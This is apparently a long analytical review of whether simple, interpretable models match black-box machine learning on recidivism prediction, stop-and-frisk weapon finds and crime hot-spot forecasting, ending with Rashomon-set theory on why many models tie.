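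They tested whether a large sample can replace a local one by training each method on Kentucky and testing it on Broward, using only the inputs that both files contain. For any charge within two years, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.617, compared with 0.659 when it was trained on Broward's own small file. The five non-interpretable methods lost between 0.035 and 0.060. Borrowing a model trained on Kentucky's file, which has a hundred times as many people, would therefore lower Broward's AUC about five times as much as choosing the explainable boosting machine over XGBoost would lower Kentucky's. Part of the loss may come from differences in how the two files define the outcome.

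When trained on Broward and tested on Kentucky, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.704 for any conviction within two years, the random forest 0.701, XGBoost 0.689 and ridge regression 0.664, although ridge had done slightly better than the other three when tested on Broward. A likely reason is that a regression applies the same weight to every extra charge, however long the record, so its predictions go wrong on unfamiliar records, whereas trees treat everyone above their last cut-off alike. A flexible model may therefore have an advantage that a test on local records doesn't reveal, even when it was trained on fewer than 2,000 people.

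### The Georgia forecasting contest

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran the largest open competition on this kind of data, inviting teams to forecast rearrest among people on parole in Georgia. More than 70 teams took part. They received the full training records and the test records without the outcomes. Because so many teams were competing for prize money, there is little reason to worry that somebody tuned a favourite method and neglected its rivals.

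The contest had three rounds. In the first, each team estimated the probability that each person in the test file would be arrested for a new felony or misdemeanour within a year of release. The organisers then removed the people who had been arrested, added supervision data on the rest, such as drug tests and employment, and asked for forecasts for the second year. The third round repeated this for the third year.

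The organisers computed Brier scores, where lower is better, separately for men and women. In *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022) worked out how well very simple forecasts would have done, such as giving each person the average rate for people of the same race, sex and age group. The table compares the best of these simple forecasts with the official scores in the National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results*, for men only.

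| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone (average rate) | 0.2148 | 0.1879 | 0.1641 |
| Best forecast from race, sex and age | 0.2100 | 0.1865 | 0.1616 |
| Fourth-placed small team | 0.1922 | 0.1685 | 0.1534 |
| Best entry of all | 0.1900 | 0.1542 | 0.1463 |

The best entry improved on the demographic forecast by about 10% in the first and third years and 17% in the second. In the first year, the fourth-placed small team was only 0.0022 behind the best entry.

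White, Rief and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, counted the methods in 25 prize-winning reports. Seventeen teams used decision trees, mostly in the form of boosting, ten used neural networks and seven used some form of regression. These categories overlap because seventeen teams combined several kinds of model. Flexible methods were clearly the most common, but the count doesn't show how much less accurate a regression would have been, because few winners relied on regression alone.

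One that did was the Duddon Evidence to Policy Research Team, a one-person team that placed fourth among small teams for men in the third year. *Predicting Recidivism in Georgia Using Lasso Regression Models with Several New Constructs* (2022) describes its LASSO, which used several hand-made inputs. These included 28 combinations of age at release and years spent in prison, and the difference between felony arrests and felony convictions, as a rough sign of plea bargaining. The entry scored 0.1534, compared with 0.1524 for the best small team, 0.1463 for the best entry overall and 0.1616 for the demographic forecast. The regression therefore achieved a little over half of the best entry's improvement on the demographic forecast.

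Chance could explain the gap of 0.001 but not the gap of 0.007. The third-year test file has 3,535 men, so if two models' probabilities for the same man typically differ by eight percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their Brier scores is about 0.001.

### Regression in the winners' own tests

Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler used XGBoost, with 135 columns and 12,651 training cases, to win the small-team prize for predicting men's recidivism in the second year. In *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2022), they report that a LASSO "performed nearly as well" on test data, although it would not have placed in the top five for accuracy. Their later article, *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, also found that many different models predict very similarly. *Model Performance*, an independent re-analysis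 of the Georgia data, found that XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.001 to 0.006 on the Brier score, with the largest lead in the second year.

A gap of 0.001 or 0.002 mattered a great deal in the rankings. The same two researchers capped all their forecasts just below 50%, so their model flagged nobody. This gave it equal false positive rates for black and white parolees, which the contest rewarded with a separate prize. Wheeler, in *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*, estimates that the cap worsened their score by 0.001 to 0.002 in the first round, and that they would have come third or fourth among the small teams without it. For an agency, an accuracy loss of that size is small next to the gain of about 0.02 that any competent model offered over the demographic forecast.

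White and colleagues go further in the 2025 synthesis and conclude that simpler models did practically as well as complex ones. The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because their comparison covers only prize-winning entries, which were close to one another almost by definition. Even among these, the best score for men in the second year was 8.5% better than the worst. By their calculation, if one model were perfect, the other would have to give a useless 50% forecast to about 270 of roughly 4,700 men to produce that gap. They consider this too small to matter in practice, though a parole officer might disagree.

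Wheeler (2022), in *New paper an open source replication of a winning recidivism prediction model*, attributes the near-ties to the size of the dataset. He writes that machine learning needs very large datasets, and that even 20,000 rows are "on the fringe" where regression comes close to tree-based models. This is one practitioner's experience, and he offers no experiment, but it fits the comparison between Broward and Kentucky.

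The small differences among the entries also help in checking later claims. A 2023 article by Lee and colleagues reported that a modified naive Bayes classifier had first-year Brier scores of 0.104 for women and 0.159 for men, compared with about 0.15 and 0.19 for the winning entries. It reported similarly low scores for logistic regression and random forest. In *Relaxed Bayes*, Wheeler reproduced the model's coefficients and found that the Brier scores had been miscalculated. The corrected scores were in the same range as everyone else's and would not have won a prize. He expects any valid analysis of these data to beat the contest results only in the third decimal place, if at all.

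### What extra predictors added

The contest encouraged teams to use outside data, and seven winning teams did. Cengiz Zopluoglu, who came third among the large teams in the first year, took this furthest. In *Forecasting Recidivism*, Zopluoglu (2022) describes turning the file's 33 first-year predictors and hundreds of local statistics, from poverty rates to lottery sales, into 644 variables. He used them to build five XGBoost models and two penalised regressions. One regression included 1,540 pairs of inputs, so it could model interactions much as boosting does.

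The entry's score for men was 0.1910, 0.001 behind the winner and 0.0012 ahead of the fourth-placed small team. Most teams that added outside data told the institute that it helped only slightly. One reason may be that the organisers had merged home areas into 25 large regions to protect people's identities, so teams could learn little about any one person's surroundings from local statistics.

Data on behaviour under supervision helped more. In the second and third years, most winners who ranked their predictors put the share of days employed and the number of jobs per year in their top five, while prior felony arrests, a leading predictor in the first year, became less important. In the independent re-analysis, XGBoost also had its largest lead over regression in the second year, so richer inputs may favour flexible models even when the number of people stays the same.

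But an officer could not have used these inputs in a real forecast because, as White and colleagues explain in the 2022 report, the supervision variables were averages over all three years. A forecast for the second year therefore used information from the third.

The 2025 synthesis warns that patterns in data entry may also have leaked information about the outcome into some of the variables. It describes how the team IdleSpeculation tried to recover the numbers behind ratios such as jobs per year, and found that the recovered denominator, a length of time, was useful for prediction. If people who were arrested tended to spend less time under supervision, that denominator partly reveals who was arrested. IdleSpeculation came second for men in the second year with a score of 0.1552, close behind the winner's 0.1542 and well ahead of the next team's 0.1619. The synthesis doesn't establish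 that leakage explains the two teams' lead.

The same doubt hangs over the largest gap between boosting and regression on the Georgia data. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* predicts any new crime within three years from 62 inputs, including the supervision variables, with settings tuned by cross-validation. These are the results on the 7,807 test cases:

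| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 74% | 0.81 |
| Gradient boosting | 73% | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 73% | 0.79 |
| Adaptive boosting | 72% | 0.79 |
| LASSO | 71% | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | 71% | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 71% | 0.76 |
| Decision tree | 69% | 0.74 |

XGBoost's lead of 0.04 over the LASSO is about twice its average lead over ridge regression in Kentucky, although the training file was less than a tenth the size of Kentucky's. Its three-point lead in accuracy means it classified about 230 more people correctly in the test file, far more than chance would produce. The LASSO beat the neural network by 0.01 on AUC and tied with it on accuracy, so flexible models did not always do better than a regression.

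The way the researchers prepared the data probably widened XGBoost's lead over the LASSO. They coded ordered categories, such as age bands, as single numbers, so the LASSO had to treat each step up in age as having the same effect. The Duddon entry avoided this by giving separate weights to combinations of age and time in prison. The study also predicts all three years at once from averages over those three years, so any leakage would have its full effect, and XGBoost can exploit such an irregular pattern better than a regression can. It is unclear how much of the 0.04 lead would remain if the models used only the facts known on the day of release. On first-year forecasts, where teams had only those facts, the leading entries were very close together.

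The decision tree in that study had 64 final groups and was 69% accurate, about the same as the much smaller falling trees, which reached 69.5% on some of the same records. So on the Georgia data, a short tree seems nearly as accurate as a large one, and both are several points less accurate than boosting. Later work on these data has mostly addressed other questions. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), for example, trains models on them to test for racial bias.

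The contest did not test short point scores. Its prizes depended only on error and fairness, so entrants had no reason to limit the number of variables. White and colleagues acknowledge this in the synthesis and suggest that future contests also reward simplicity. Wheeler suspects that simple regression weights would not win a prize on these data but would do well enough for an agency to prefer them.

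## Results on policing data

Flexible models could have more of an advantage on police records than on court and prison records, because the files are large and the outcome often depends on location, with dozens of precincts that may each follow a different pattern. But an officer on the street has only a few seconds to decide and no time to enter data, so only a very short model is useful there.

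### Which street stops found a weapon

Goel and colleagues studied stops in New York in which the officer suspected the person of illegally carrying a weapon. They trained their models on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested them on 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in about 3% of the test stops.

Their first model was a logistic regression. Its inputs included the person's age, sex, race and build, the time and place of the stop, how long the officer had watched the person, and the reasons for the stop that the officer had ticked on the form. Another input was a local hit rate, the share of the previous year's stops that found a weapon, weighted toward nearby stops. The researchers then added every pair of inputs, such as "suspicious clothing" combined with "precinct 69", for a total of 7,705 variables.

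This regression had an AUC of 0.83 on the test stops, and so did a random forest of 1,000 trees. The 10% of stops that the regression ranked highest contained 58% of the weapons, against 57% for the forest. The top half contained 87% for the regression and 88% for the forest. Goel and colleagues kept the regression because it was much faster to fit and its probabilities were slightly better calibrated. With 7,705 terms, though, the regression is too complex to follow, as is the forest. Their similar accuracy suggests that pairs of inputs capture nearly everything the forest could.

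They then simplified the regression in two steps. The first kept only 98 variables, with no combinations of them: 18 possible reasons for a stop, 77 precincts and three types of location (public housing, public transit and everywhere else). None of the 18 reasons was allowed to lower the estimated chance of a weapon. Thirteen got a weight of zero, including "furtive movements". The other five had positive weights: a suspicious object (2.6), sights and sounds of criminal activity (0.8), a suspicious bulge (0.6), an ongoing investigation (0.1) and a witness report (0.1).

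The second step rounded these five weights to whole numbers, which left three points for a suspicious object, one for sights and sounds of criminal activity, and one for a suspicious bulge. The weights for precinct and location type stayed as they were, but an officer never sees them. They are already included in a threshold for each area:

area threshold = citywide cut-off − precinct weight − location weight

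As an invented example, suppose the citywide cut-off is 0, the precinct's weight is −1.2 and the weight for public housing is −0.8. The threshold in that precinct's public housing is 0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. An officer there who notices a bulge under a man's jacket has one point and should not stop him. If the officer also hears sounds of a crime, the total is two and the stop can go ahead. If the weight for public transit is +1.2, the threshold in the same precinct's subway stations is 0, so officers there would make stops as they did before.

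| Model | What it uses | Stops needed to find half the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 7,705 variables | 6% |
| Reduced regression | 98 variables | about 8% |
| Rounded score | 3 reasons and a threshold for each area | 8% |
| Rounded score, one citywide threshold | 3 reasons | considerably more |

Rounding barely reduced accuracy, as in the pretrial cases where a regression rounded to two predictors did about as well as a random forest. The loss came from the first step, when the researchers dropped the combinations and most of the inputs. The short score needed 8% of the stops officers actually made, compared with 6% for the full model. That is a third more stops to find the same number of weapons, or roughly 5,800 more over the two test years. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test stops included more than 8,000 weapons. The difference in accuracy matters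 to the people stopped, although the short score would still have avoided 92% of the stops.

The simpler score also improved racial balance less than the full model did. Black people made up 61% of all test stops, 44% of the 10% that the full model ranked highest, and 49% of the 10% that the score ranked highest.

Dropping the area thresholds reduced accuracy more than any other simplification, probably because hit rates varied by place, from under 1% in some public housing to more than 30% for transit stops in certain precincts. High-crime precincts tended to have high thresholds because officers there made so many stops that found nothing.

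Officers can also become more selective without a model. Stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon fell by 88%, to 3,985 in the last four months of 2013, after court rulings against the police and the election of a mayor who opposed the practice. The share that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimate that the same number of stops, chosen by their full model, would have found a weapon 17% of the time. The model's advantage is therefore much smaller when officers make few stops than when they make many.

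### Rule lists against the three-reason score

Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS, their algorithm for finding rule lists, on 325,800 frisks and searches in New York from 2008 to 2012. Police found a weapon in 10,885 of them (3.3%).

The resulting lists were very short. One flagged stops where the officer reported a suspicious object, stops in the transit system, and no others. With a smaller penalty for each rule, CORELS also flagged stops in Manhattan outside public housing. Without data on borough and type of location, the simplest list flagged stops with a suspicious object and stops indoors.

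All of these lists found at least 40% of the weapons on average while flagging well under 25% of the stops, and some found more than half. By comparison, the three-reason score with a single citywide threshold of 2 or higher found less than 25% of the weapons. With a threshold of 1, it found about as many as the best rule list but flagged over 30% of the stops.

The score allows few useful thresholds, which is part of the problem. The total can reach 3 only with a suspicious object, because the other two reasons add up to 2, so a threshold of 3 is the same as the single rule "suspicious object". The next useful threshold, 1, adds everyone with a bulge or with sights and sounds of crime. A court or police department that wanted something in between would need a score with finer point values.

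The rule lists gained from including transit stops. The rule "suspicious object" finds under 25% of the weapons. The list that adds only transit stops finds at least 40%, so transit stops without a suspicious object account for at least 15% of all the weapons. The citywide score had no information on location, so it could not distinguish transit stops from other stops.

Goel and colleagues had recommended the version of the score with area thresholds, and had already shown that the citywide version does considerably worse. The recommended version found half the weapons from 8% of stops, which looks better than any of the rule lists. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the score's is based on all stops on suspicion of a weapon in 2011 and 2012, and the rule lists' only on frisks and searches over five years. But the score with area thresholds distinguishes 77 precincts, while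 the rule lists could distinguish only the five boroughs. CORELS therefore seems to have outperformed a weakened version of the score, and would probably have done worse than the full version.

The comparison shows how much a short model depends on its inputs. Adding one fact about location improved the results more than any plausible change in how an algorithm chooses the points would. Both models are interpretable, so the comparison provides no evidence about black-box models.

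### Standard algorithms on the 2014 stops

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with black-box models on a smaller 2014 dataset that the New York Civil Liberties Union compiled from police records. It covers 29,595 frisks and searches, about 5% of which found a weapon. They ran the seven other algorithms, which included logistic regression, a support vector machine, AdaBoost, a random forest and CART, at default settings.

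Logistic regression, the support vector machine and AdaBoost had the highest true positive rates but also the highest false positive rates. CORELS had an intermediate true positive rate and a relatively low false positive rate. Its rule list flagged transit stops, suspicious bulges and suspicious objects, and it was essentially the same in all ten folds. Angelino and colleagues conclude that CORELS performs at least as well as the other methods.

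Their results can't establish this, because each method is shown at only one cut-off. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80, and its scores for armed and unarmed people follow bell curves of equal width. With a strict cut-off, it flags 57% of the armed people and 15% of the unarmed. With a looser one, it flags 75% and 30%. Someone who saw only these two pairs of numbers might think they came from different models, one better than the other. On the 2014 file, the looser cut-off would flag about 260 more people with weapons and about 4,200 more without. Accuracy alone can't determine whether that is an improvement, because the answer depends on how bad it is to search an unarmed person.

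Few stops found a weapon, so the researchers repeated those that did until they made up half the training data. This also set the cut-offs without anyone choosing them. As in Berk's forests, such resampling moves the effective cut-off, here from 50% to about 5%, which treats a missed weapon as 19 times as bad as a fruitless search. In practice, each method distorts the probabilities in its own way, and a list of three rules has only a few groups to flag or not flag, which is probably why the methods ended up at such different points.

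Each test fold also contained only about 140 weapons, so chance alone would move a true positive rate of 60% by about four percentage points between folds. The 2014 results are consistent with a short rule list being either as accurate as the black boxes or moderately less accurate.

### Forecasting where crime will happen

Police departments also forecast where crime will occur. The usual method divides a city into a grid of small cells, predicts the number of crimes in each, and marks the cells with the highest predictions as hot spots for extra patrols. The simplest forecast counts past crimes in each cell and assumes that the same cells will have the most crime again.

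Wheeler, a co-winner of one of the Georgia contest's prizes, tested this against more complex methods. Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020), in *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, forecast robberies in Dallas in cells of 200 by 200 feet. They compared four methods on the same grid:

- the count of earlier crimes in each cell;
- kernel density estimation, which spreads each past crime over the surrounding area and adds up the results;
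- risk terrain modelling, a readable method that scores a cell by its closeness to places such as liquor stores;
- a random forest of 500 trees at default settings.

The forest greatly outperformed kernel density estimation and risk terrain modelling on several measures of accuracy, but only slightly outperformed the count of earlier crimes.

The readable risk terrain model did much worse than the forest, while an even simpler model, a count of past crimes, nearly matched it. In *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas* (2020), Wheeler gives two reasons for the risk terrain model's poor result. The risk near a shop that cashes cheques falls gradually with distance, but the model treats every place within a set distance alike. It also gives each kind of place the same effect across the whole city. The forest has neither limitation, but Wheeler writes that this flexibility and simple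 interpretation are "fundamentally conflicting goals". That is true of models that try to explain crime by nearby features. A count of past crimes avoids this trade-off because a resident could check it with a map and a list of robberies, although it doesn't explain why a corner is dangerous.

Wheeler and Steenbeek also trained a forest on only the coordinates of each cell. It did worse than the main forest but still forecast very well, which suggests that much of a forest's accuracy comes from learning where robberies already happen.

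The largest public test was the Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge, which the National Institute of Justice ran for Portland, Oregon. Five students, 42 small teams or businesses and 15 large businesses forecast calls to the police starting in March 2017. The forecasts covered four categories (all calls, burglary, car theft and street crime) over five periods, from one week to three months. Each entrant could design its own grid.

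The organisers scored each forecast on two measures. The first, the predictive accuracy index (PAI), divides the share of crimes that fell in the hot spots by the share of the city's area that the hot spots covered. If hot spots covering 0.5% of the city contained 30% of the crimes, the PAI would be 60. The second, the prediction efficiency index (PEI), divides the number of crimes in the chosen cells by the most that any choice of the same number of cells could have captured, so a perfect forecast scores 1. Each track had 40 prizes, one for each combination of four types of call, five periods and two measures.

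*A simple crime hotspot forecasting algorithm* (Bogucki, Milczek and Miziuła, 2020) describes an entry that refined the simple count. It gave more weight to recent crimes and to crimes from the same days of the year, and each crime also added a little to nearby points, in case it had fallen just over the border of a cell. The team used past data to tune the four numbers that controlled these adjustments. The model ran so fast that the team could also try a huge number of grids with cells of different sizes and positions.

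The entry had the best score of all three tracks in each of the seven categories with the most calls, which ranged from 3,876 calls in one week to 55,744 in three months. No other entrant led all three tracks in more than four categories. The entry's PAI for all calls over three months was 60.5, and its PEI for all calls over two months was 0.989. The team also won its own track for burglaries over three months, but attributed this to luck because there were only 268 burglaries. It had even less faith in forecasts for categories like burglaries in one week, when there were 20.

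Bogucki and colleagues are cautious about why their method succeeded. Every team used a different grid, so nobody can tell whether the simple count predicted better than other methods or the team just found better grids. A complex model that takes hours to train can be tested on only a few grids, so the simple method got far more tuning than its rivals, the reverse of the usual problem in recidivism studies. The Dallas comparison is cleaner because all the methods used the same cells, and there the forest had a slight lead.

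The scores also depend on the grid, for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Many small cells raise PAI and a few large ones raise PEI, so one forecast can't do well on both. Bogucki and colleagues could not tell which measure gave them the better chance of winning, so they tossed a coin to choose one for each category.

Entries that used more complex methods also won. One used a more elaborate kernel method that clearly beat standard density maps at forecasting rare crimes. According to Amstat News (2018), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, no single algorithm did well across all categories and periods.

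Lee, O and Eck, in *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, used an even simpler algorithm that runs in an Excel spreadsheet. It first finds the places that are hot spots year after year, then counts the crimes in each during the months just before the forecast. They tested it on Portland and Cincinnati, report high accuracy, and suggest that researchers reconsider more complicated models. Their earlier report to the National Institute of Justice (2017) left forecasts for periods shorter than a month to future work. The two steps are similar to what Bogucki and colleagues did with weights, which makes the approach plausible, but the study is weaker evidence than a test against a forest on the same grid.

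Simple counts of past events work well for places because places change slowly. A shopping centre with many police calls this year will probably have many next year, and its past count already reflects the causes that a complex model would have to infer from other data. Bogucki and colleagues give this reason for leaving out weather, demographics and social media. A person's record is less informative, since most defendants have only a few past arrests and people change as they age.

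### An accuracy of 83% in Toronto

A study of arrests in Toronto shows that two models can perform equally well without either having learned much. In *Predicting Arrest Release Outcomes*, Adebayo, Ahmed and Oyeleke (2025) used 5,226 arrests for marijuana possession between 1997 and 2002 to predict whether the police released the person, which happened in 82.9% of cases. They trained a random forest of 500 trees and a logistic regression on 70% of the data and tested both on the rest.

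| | Accuracy | AUC | Detained people correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.4% | 0.726 | 17 of 267 |
| Logistic regression | 83.2% | 0.733 | 18 of 267 |
| Always predict release | 83.0% | 0.500 | 0 of 267 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates, which imply a test set of 1,567 people, 1,300 of whom the police released. Always predicting release would have been right 1,300 times, compared with 1,307 for the forest and 1,304 for the regression. On the training data, the forest made 628 errors in its internal check, which tests each tree on cases that the tree had not seen. Always predicting release would have made 625.

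Adebayo and colleagues recognise that both models are poor at identifying people the police detained, but they also say that both predict releases well. A model that predicts release for almost everyone will always score well on that measure.

The models did learn something, since both rank a released person above a detained one about 73% of the time, as measured by AUC. In the regression, each earlier appearance in police records lowered the odds of release by about 30%. The problem, as with the Philadelphia regression, is the 50% cut-off. With a cut-off nearer 83%, either model would have identified far more of the detained people but raised more false alarms. The regression's AUC is 0.007 higher, less than half the standard error of either figure, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

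The study also kept the data file's row numbers as a predictor. They carry no information about an arrest, but a forest can fit noise to them, which may have slightly reduced its accuracy. The outcome is a decision by the police, so a more accurate model would better reproduce officers' decisions, including any bias in them. Race was among the regression's significant predictors, and white people's odds of release were 1.44 times those of Black people with otherwise similar records.

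### Weapons that nobody looked for

A deeper problem with the New York results is that police can record a weapon only if somebody looks for one. Angelino and colleagues started with 376,488 stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Officers had frisked or searched the person in 87% of them, and nobody knows how many people in the other 13% were armed.

The two New York studies differed in how they handled people whom officers stopped but did not frisk. Goel and colleagues kept them in the data, so nearly all of them count as unarmed. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 stops, 100 of them of armed people, and officers frisk 90% of those stopped in the first and 50% in the second. Officers will record about 90 weapons in the first and 50 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate stops in the first neighbourhood as almost twice as likely to find a weapon, although the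 true risk is the same. A flexible model can learn such patterns in more detail than a three-reason score, so part of its lead could come from predicting which people officers frisk.

Angelino and colleagues kept only people whom officers had frisked or searched. This removes the false "unarmed" labels, but the resulting rule list was fitted only to people whom an officer had found suspicious enough to frisk or search. It might be much less accurate for everyone else.

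The New York bail study got around a similar gap by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. In principle, the same approach would work with officers who frisk often and those who frisk rarely, but the stop-and-frisk forms don't identify the officer.

Goel and colleagues deal with the problem by limiting how police would use the model. An officer would first decide in the usual way whether to stop someone, and only then check the score. The score could therefore cancel a stop but never prompt one, and it would apply only to people like those in its training data. They also expect the model to need regular updates as officers change their behaviour. Some officers may report suspicious objects more often once they know that one is worth three points.

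The inputs may also be unreliable, because officers fill in the form after the stop. Officers can only guess a person's age, height and weight beforehand, but when Goel and colleagues added realistic errors to all three, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.1 percentage points. The recorded reasons for the stop are harder to check. An officer who has just found a knife has more reason to tick "suspicious object" than one who has found nothing. If that often affects what officers record, the strongest predictor in both the score and the rule lists partly reflects the result of the search, and every model in these comparisons would perform worse in real use than it did here.

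The same concern applies to newer work that uses richer data. *Prose and Cons* uses large language models to analyse the full text of officers' accounts of stops in Philadelphia, with the discovery of contraband as a main outcome. Written accounts contain far more detail than tick boxes, so a black box might finally outperform a short score on them. But they also give officers more room to justify the search in hindsight.

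## Why so many models reach the same accuracy

Ten very different methods tied on the Broward records. Even on the Kentucky records, which cover a hundred times as many people, the best interpretable model trailed boosting by less than 0.01 AUC on most outcomes. Part of the reason is that the data in each file limit how accurate any model can be.

### The lowest error the records allow

A model must give the same prediction to all defendants whose entries in the dataset are identical. If 60 of 100 such defendants are arrested again, any model, including a neural network with a billion weights, will get at least 40 of the 100 predictions wrong.

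The same count works for a whole file. Sort people into groups with identical entries, take the less common outcome in each group, and add up:

| Group | People | New arrest | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 350 | 145 | 105 |

No model can be wrong about fewer than 105 of these 350 people, or 30%, so none can be more than 70% accurate.

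Angelino and colleagues call this the equivalent points bound. Their rule-list search, CORELS, uses it to discard bad lists early, and treats two people as identical if they meet exactly the same candidate conditions, even if their ages differ. SLIM, which searches for point scores, can use the same fact. Its program has a variable for each person that equals 1 if the score gets that person wrong. If two people have identical entries and opposite outcomes, exactly one of their variables must be 1 whatever the points are. Adding this as a constraint gives the solver a lower bound on the error before it tries any scores.

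Finer features never increase the number of unavoidable errors, and they can reduce it by separating people whose risks differ, as exact ages did in the example of prisoners aged 40 or older. A feature that split group A into halves with 40 and 20 arrests would cut its unavoidable errors from 40 to 30, while one that split it into halves with 30 arrests each would leave them at 40.

If the data are detailed enough to make every person in the file unique, the computed error floor is zero, but a model still couldn't predict perfectly for new people. For example, a file might contain pairs of people with identical data, each with a true risk of 50%. No model can be expected to predict such people's outcomes correctly more than half the time. But in about half of the pairs, both people have the same outcome by chance, so the floor computed from the file is only about 25%. With groups of 100 such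 people instead of pairs, it would be about 46%. The computed floor is therefore reliable only when the groups are large, and the lowest achievable error for new people is usually higher.

That real limit depends on the distribution of people's true risks, given the recorded facts. Suppose those risks are spread evenly from 15% to 75%, averaging 45%, about the reoffending rate in ProPublica's file. A model that gave everyone's exact risk would be right 65% of the time and have an AUC of 0.70. The spread is invented, so these figures don't estimate the limit in Broward, where some models have done slightly better. But they show that a model with an accuracy in the mid-60s could already be using all the predictive information in the file.

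### Room for many near-best models

In the same example, a third of the people have a risk between 40% and 60%. The best prediction for them is right only 55% of the time on average. A model that guessed at random for each of them, and made the best prediction for everyone else, would be only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the best model. Two such models would give different predictions for one person in six. So when many people have a risk close to 50%, models can make quite different predictions and still have nearly the same accuracy.

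In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named the tendency of many different models to reach about the same accuracy the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) used it to argue for simple models in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given kind whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best. If the best tree is wrong 33% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong at most 34% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that kind that belong to the set.

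The basic idea is that a large set of near-best models probably contains a simple one, but a small set may not. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 500 are simple and 1% are near-best. If the simple models were scattered at random, the chance that none of them was near-best would be 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If only 0.1% of the models were near-best, that chance would be 61%.

Semenova and colleagues call the random scatter artificial, since simple models could all lie in a region where none predicts well. Their more realistic theorem replaces it with three conditions. Every near-best complex model must have a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give nearly the same outputs. The measure of error must be smooth, so that nearly equal outputs have nearly equal errors, which rules out using the share of wrong predictions. The set of near-best models must also be large compared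 with the distance between the complex models and their simple neighbours. Under these conditions there are many simple near-best models, and a larger set contains more of them.

The first condition, that every good complex model has a close simple neighbour, matters most. If it holds, a simple model with similar error exists however small the set is. The size of the set only determines whether the neighbour falls inside the margin and how many such neighbours there are. But if the true risk depends on a combination of four facts, a three-line score may be far from it. In Kentucky, a RiskSLIM score that used only the number of prior arrests performed much worse than boosting, as one would expect from a model too simple to come close.

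### How noisy outcomes favour simple models

The 2019 argument leaves open why near-best models should be so common in the first place. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give noise as the cause, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs can't predict. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about a share L of people and each outcome then flips with probability ρ, its error becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L. With 20% of outcomes flipped, an error of 10% becomes 26%, and the variance of the error on one person, L(1 − L), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
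2. With more variable errors, performance on the training data is a worse guide to performance on new people.
3. Analysts see this in cross-validation and switch to a simpler kind of model, such as shallower trees.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share is near-best, because each extra level of a tree adds bad trees much faster than good ones. An even simpler model may then be among them.

The steps were tested on public datasets. As more outcomes were flipped, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees and fewer boosting rounds. On 19 datasets, the share of near-best models fell as the trees got deeper or the linear models used more inputs.

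Only one of their datasets comes from criminal justice, the Broward data, which has 6,907 people and 13 features. For this dataset and 11 others, they counted every near-best sparse tree with up to four levels, then flipped up to 25% of the outcomes and counted again. The number of near-best trees rose on average. Before any flipping, the Broward data already had more of them than datasets with almost no noise, such as one of car ratings. That comparison is weaker evidence than the flipping, because the cleaner datasets are also much smaller.

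The experiments support the claim that noise produces many near-best models, though Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link rests mostly on experiments, without tight mathematical bounds. There is weaker evidence that one of those models is both simple and as accurate as a black box, and that evidence depends on step 3. In this argument, simple models match complex ones because cross-validation has already favoured them, so the argument doesn't apply where cross-validation favours the complex model.

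A large dataset makes that more likely. In the formula behind step 2, the main part of the possible gap between training and test error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. A hundred times more data therefore cuts it to a tenth, which gives the analyst less reason to simplify. So the theory fits the results from Broward, where no kind of model led, and from Kentucky, where boosting led slightly.

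The 2019 paper also compared five methods, from logistic regression to boosting, on 38 general datasets. Where the Rashomon ratio was largest, all five came within about five percentage points of one another. (Even the largest ratios were around 10^−37 percent, because almost every possible seven-level tree predicts poorly.) Five points is a wide margin for recidivism, where a CART tree and the best boosted model would fall within it. The theory has the same limitation, because the analyst chooses how close to the best a model must be to count as "near-best". XGBoost's lead of 0.008 over the explainable boosting machine in Kentucky would fit inside a margin of 0.01, so the theory can't settle whether gaps of that size are real or matter in practice.

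Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to tabular data with noisy outcomes, and to cases where simpler functions can approximate the complex ones well enough. The claim doesn't cover image recognition, because the labels there aren't noisy (a picture of a chair always shows a chair). *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the extreme case, in which a complicated function produces the labels with no noise.

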